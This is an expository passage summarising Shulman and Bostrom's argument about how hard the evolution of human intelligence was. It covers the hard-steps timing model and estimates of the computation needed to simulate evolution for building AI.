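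Timing provides more evidence. Suppose the evolution of intelligence needs n hard steps, each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. On planets where all n steps occur in time, the chance that they finish within the first fraction f of the habitable period is f<sup>n</sup>. If Earth stays habitable for 5.5 billion years and 1.1 billion remain, humans appeared after 80 per cent of that period. The chance of finishing that early is 21 per cent with seven hard steps, but only about one in five billion with a hundred. So there were probably few hard steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

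This is encouraging for engineers, since it suggests that an ape's brain didn't become a human one through a long series of lucky accidents. But the model doesn't limit how improbable a single step can be, so engineers may still face one very hard problem. And since the evidence stops at human intelligence, it doesn't show how difficult it would be to go further.

Engineers could in theory avoid the need for insight by repeating evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of nervous systems within one year would take 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> operations a second, although the figures they list give a lower end nearer 10<sup>34</sup>. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 managed about 10<sup>16</sup>. Machines have become much faster since, but even the low estimate is still far beyond them. A designer could greatly reduce the computation by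 selecting for intelligence alone, without also evolving immune systems and digestion. Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether this would reduce it by a factor of 10<sup>5</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup>.

Their model also can't detect some kinds of dead end. An early type of nervous system might spread quickly, fill every available niche and prevent a type with more potential from evolving. Shulman and Bostrom think that human engineers could fall into a similar trap, as the lock-in around today's processors suggests, but that they are better able than evolution to abandon an approach and try a new one.
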